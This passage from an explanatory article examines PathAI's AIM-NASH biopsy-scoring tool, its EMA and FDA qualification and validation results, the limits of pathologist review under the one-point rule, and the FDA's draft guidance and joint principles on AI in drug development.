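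The pathologist sees the tool's scores alongside the slide and can switch on a coloured layer that marks where the tool found each feature. In the main validation study, pathologists rated this layer useful or very useful only about 35% to 44% of the time, depending on the feature.

### What the pathologist can overrule

One pathologist using AIM-NASH replaces the panel of three. The pathologist checks that the sample is good enough, looks for signs of other diseases and reviews each score. If their own judgement is within one point of the tool's score, they accept the tool's score. If the difference is two points or more, they reject it and a second pathologist helps to reach a consensus. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score stands.

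The one-point rule is meant to keep individual habits from bringing back the inconsistency the tool removes. But one stage of scarring is the difference between success and failure for a patient in a trial. Suppose a patient starts at stage 3, and a year later the tool scores the biopsy as stage 2 while the pathologist sees stage 3. Under the rule, the pathologist accepts the 2, and the trial counts the patient as improved.

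Such disagreements are common. In the validation study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, but by two points in fewer than 2%. The tool's score therefore nearly always became the final one. The FDA (2025) describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation", but under the one-point rule they would be responsible for many scores they would not have given themselves.

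### What the validation found

PathAI's main study used 1,501 biopsies from trials of three drugs. Panels of experts set a reference score for each biopsy, with two readers and a third to break ties. The company compared three scoring methods against this reference. The table gives their agreement with it as weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

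| Feature | Individual pathologists | AIM-NASH alone | AIM-NASH with a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The tool clearly did better than individual pathologists on inflammation and ballooning, the features on which they disagree most. It made almost no difference for fat or scarring. That limits its value, because scarring predicts patients' long-term health better than the other features do.

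Adding a pathologist to the tool raised agreement by 0.017 at most. A gain this small is to be expected if the pathologist can change only the rare scores that are off by two points. The pathologist is still useful for rejecting bad samples and noticing other liver diseases, but the result gives little reason to think that the review corrects ordinary scoring errors.

Pathologists who used the tool also agreed almost perfectly with one another, with kappas between 0.906 and 1. Without it, their kappas for scarring ranged from 0.091 to 0.735. The improvement is real and useful for a trial, but because the pathologists had mostly accepted the same score from the tool, it is not evidence that several experts independently reached the same conclusion.

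PathAI (2025) calls the algorithm "100% repeatable", which is true when it scores the same image twice. When technicians rescanned the same slides on different days, 93% to 96% of the scores matched. When three laboratories scanned them, 85% to 91% matched, and for three of the four features PathAI failed to show that agreement exceeded its 85% target. The tool was still far more consistent than two pathologists.

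EMA noticed a possible systematic error in the scarring scores. Compared with individual pathologists, AIM-NASH was worse at recognising stage 1 and at ruling out stage 3. It was 9.3 percentage points better at identifying patients who were at stage 2 or 3, but 8.6 points worse at excluding those who were not. A trial might therefore enrol more patients whose disease is too mild or too advanced. EMA thought it debatable whether these differences were due to chance. One possible reason for them is that only 4.5% of the training images used to recognise scar tissue came from stage 1, compared with 35% from stage 4. PathAI had tried to compensate by giving rare stages more weight.

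### The conditions for using it

On 27 February 2025, EMA's human medicines committee (CHMP) adopted a qualification opinion on AIM-NASH, the agency's first for an AI-based method. Qualification means that the regulator accepts a method for a stated purpose in drug development. It does not permit anyone to sell a drug or to use AIM-NASH to diagnose patients.

The committee accepted the tool for phase 2 and phase 3 trials, both for choosing patients and for measuring results. It attached several conditions:

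- A qualified pathologist must review every biopsy and accept or reject each score.
- Laboratories must use one model of scanner, the Aperio AT2.
- The opinion covers only the "locked" version, which does not go on learning.
- A company that uses the tool must report every later change to it, however small, in its application for the drug. Major changes may require a new qualification.

EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so the drug companies are responsible for the reporting. It also warned that the tool could become less accurate as laboratories, scanners and patients change, even if nobody alters the software. All the validation data came from the United States, so the committee recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future study.

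The FDA qualified AIM-NASH on 8 December 2025, almost six years after its first meeting with PathAI about the tool. AIM-NASH was the first AI tool the agency qualified for drug development. Qualification is rare for any kind of method. The FDA had qualified only 11 biomarkers by the start of 2026, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication.

In its announcement, the FDA says that pathologists using the tool agreed with the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. PathAI says in its release that the tool is as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. The FDA's wording is safer, because in an extra analysis for the EMA, a panel of pathologists agreed with the reference slightly better than the tool and its reviewer did, though the gap was within the accepted margin.

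Companies can now use AIM-NASH for its qualified purpose without asking the FDA to review it again. This is the main point of qualification, but it also means that an error the agency missed could affect every MASH drug whose maker relies on the tool.

### A failed trial that the tool would have passed

The WAYFIND trial tested semaglutide with two other drugs, cilofexor and firsocostat, in patients with cirrhosis from MASH. The combination missed its main goal of reducing scarring when pathologists read the biopsies by hand, but met it when they read them with the help of PathAI's tool. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* argues that using the tool from the start could have sped up approval of a treatment for patients who have none.

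PathAI may be right, because random errors by pathologists do hide real effects. But the tool could also have produced the same result by scoring some other change in the tissue as reduced scarring. The biopsies can't settle the question, because the dispute is about how to read them, but following the patients for longer could, if it showed whether those with better scores had less liver failure.

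*AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, the paper on the tool's development, provides some evidence of this kind. The tool's scores predicted which patients with advanced scarring would stay free of progression, so it measures something that matters to patients. However, those scores were on a continuous scale, which is finer than the whole stages that trials count. A score that predicts how untreated disease develops may also fail to predict whether patients benefit when a drug changes that score.

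PathAI's reanalyses of other trials did not always make the drug look better. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the central pathologist found a clear improvement in disease activity in 56% of treated patients and 26% of those on placebo, while AIM-NASH found 41% and 19%. In a semaglutide trial, the tool showed that higher doses worked better but made the lower doses look less effective. EMA took these mixed results as a sign that the tool doesn't systematically favour drugs. That is reasonable, although the reanalyses covered only five trials and used the tool without a pathologist.

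A company should at least have to choose its method of reading the biopsies before it sees the results. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing under each of two methods, a company that could report the better result would have up to a 5% chance of success.

### An error that no single biopsy reveals

Signing off on each biopsy protects against errors that a reviewer can see on the slide, but it works poorly against a small error that the tool makes in the same direction across many biopsies.

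An error that affects both groups equally usually makes a drug look less effective. An error that affects only treated patients is more dangerous because it can make an ineffective drug look effective. For example, if a drug removed fat from the liver but did nothing for scars, the change in the tissue's appearance might cause the tool to score scarring one stage too low in 10% of the treated patients who had not improved. Nobody has shown that AIM-NASH does this, but a new type of drug could change tissue in ways that were absent from the tool's training slides.

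Suppose the trial has 300 patients in each group and scarring truly improves in 20% of each. The tool would count 60 improved patients on placebo. In the treated group it would count 84, made up of the 60 who improved and 24 of the 240 who did not. The drug would appear to work despite having no effect on scarring, because chance would produce a difference as large as 28% against 20% only about 2% of the time.

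Even an honest and careful pathologist would probably not notice the errors, and the trial's result would be wrong. Each wrong score is off by one stage, so the pathologist should accept it under the rule. The 24 errors make up 8% of the treated group's biopsies, and pathologists already disagree with the tool by one point roughly two to three times as often. Trials also normally conceal which patients received the drug, so the pathologist can't see that all the errors are in the treated group.

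The pattern would show up only if someone compared the treated and placebo groups. EMA advises companies to check whether a drug's effect changes when they use human scores for the slides that pathologists rejected. That check would miss the error, because pathologists would have accepted all 24 biopsies. PathAI's monitoring plan is more promising because it records one-point disagreements and compares some scores with those of expert panels. A statistician could test whether pathologists would have scored scarring higher than the tool more often in treated patients than in placebo patients. Companies could also have pathologists read a random sample from each group without seeing the tool's scores, then compare both readings with blood tests and scans.

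Trials may eventually need fewer biopsies. The FDA has accepted a first proposal for a non-invasive measure that could replace them, though acceptance only starts the qualification process.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI evidence

Most AI used in drug development will never go through qualification. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs (law firm Morgan Lewis, *FDA's AI-Assisted Review*). The draft covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to discover drugs or to do office work such as drafting an application.

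It sets out seven steps for deciding whether to trust a model for a particular job. Its main example is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for monitoring after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict which participants are at low risk and can go home.

| Step | In the monitoring example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which participants can safely go home after the dose? |
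| 2. Define the context of use | The model sorts participants into low and high risk, and the company states what other evidence, if any, will count |
| 3. Assess the model's risk | Judge how much the decision depends on the model and what a mistake could do |
| 4. Plan how to establish its credibility | Choose the test data and the acceptable rate of missed reactions |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Test the model on patients it has not seen |
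| 6. Document the results | Report the error rates and any departures from the plan |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Use it, add other evidence, test it further, or change or abandon the plan |

Risk in the third step combines *model influence*, which is how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how serious a wrong decision would be. The draft gives no formula, but it helps to think of risk as the product of the two, because lowering either one lowers the risk. Both are high in the example because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and someone wrongly sent home could die.

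A human check can lower the model's influence. Suppose 1,000 people take the drug, 20 of them will have the reaction, and the model wrongly labels two of those 20 as low risk, so they have it at home. If a doctor examined everyone independently and caught half of the model's mistakes, the number would fall to one. If the doctor only read the model's label and caught a tenth of the mistakes, the number would be 1.8 on average, and the model would have almost as much influence as before. Neither check would change the consequence of a mistake, because the reaction would be just as dangerous. To reduce the consequence, the company could give people at home a monitor and make sure an ambulance could reach them quickly.

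Another example in the draft is a model that checks whether vials contain enough of an injectable drug. The company also measures a sample from each batch before releasing the batch. That measurement lowers the model's influence because it doesn't depend on the model.

By the same reasoning, a pathologist's signature lowers the influence of AIM-NASH only a little, because the tool's score stands unless it is off by two points. The consequence is high because the scores can decide whether a drug reaches the market. Having a person sign every biopsy is therefore not enough for a company to call the risk low.

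The guidance was still a draft in the second half of 2026, when the law firm Covington & Burling compared it with the FDA's new discussion paper on generative AI. Tala Fakhouri, the former FDA official for AI policy, told BioPharma Dive that she did not expect Commissioner Makary's departure to change the agency's approach to companies' use of AI. She wants simpler rules on how to validate AI tools for trials, but said new guidance would probably take at least a year.

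### Shared principles

In January 2026 the FDA and EMA published ten joint principles for good AI practice in drug development. The principles, which are short and not binding, ask for AI that is human-centric by design, has a clear context of use and gets as much scrutiny as its risk warrants. They also ask developers to manage their data properly and keep monitoring a system after they introduce it.

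The principles don't require a person to approve each output. Their most useful point on human oversight is that developers should assess the whole system, including how people interact with the AI. PathAI did part of this by testing AIM-NASH with and without a pathologist. A fuller test would mix deliberately wrong scores with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones pathologists rejected, as researchers have done with radiologists and intensive care doctors.

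### How Europe decides on a drug

A company that wants to sell a new MASH drug throughout the EU applies to EMA. The CHMP, the committee that qualified AIM-NASH, appoints two of its members as rapporteur and co-rapporteur to lead the assessment. Experts from national drug agencies do much of the work. They examine the evidence and send the company questions, and other committee members comment. The assessment can take up to 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions.

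The committee has a member from each EU country and some additional experts. It tries to reach a consensus and otherwise decides by majority vote. Members who disagree can have their reasons attached to the opinion. The opinion is scientific advice. The European Commission makes the legally binding decision to grant or refuse marketing authorisation after consulting the member states, and it nearly always follows the committee.

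No European official therefore has the role of the FDA office director who signs an approval letter. Spreading the decision among many people makes it harder for one careless or pressured official to let a bad drug through. This arrangement gives much less protection against an error in the biopsy scores, because every member votes on the same trial results. The committee may also be slow to doubt a tool it qualified itself. The rapporteurs could guard against this by asking for the comparison between treatment groups whenever a company relies on AIM-NASH.

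European regulators also use AI in their own work. In 2024 EMA and the heads of the national agencies published principles for their staff's use of large language models. Under these principles, staff should take care with the information they enter, think critically about the output and check it, keep learning about the tools, and know whom to ask about concerns. The agencies should set rules for use, train staff and monitor the risks. EMA's tools include Scientific Explorer, an AI search system that helps regulators find earlier scientific advice and decisions.

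EMA and the FDA both leave most of the checking to the individual user. EMA has published its rules for staff, but many of the FDA's safeguards for Elsa exist only in a disclaimer, training and public statements.
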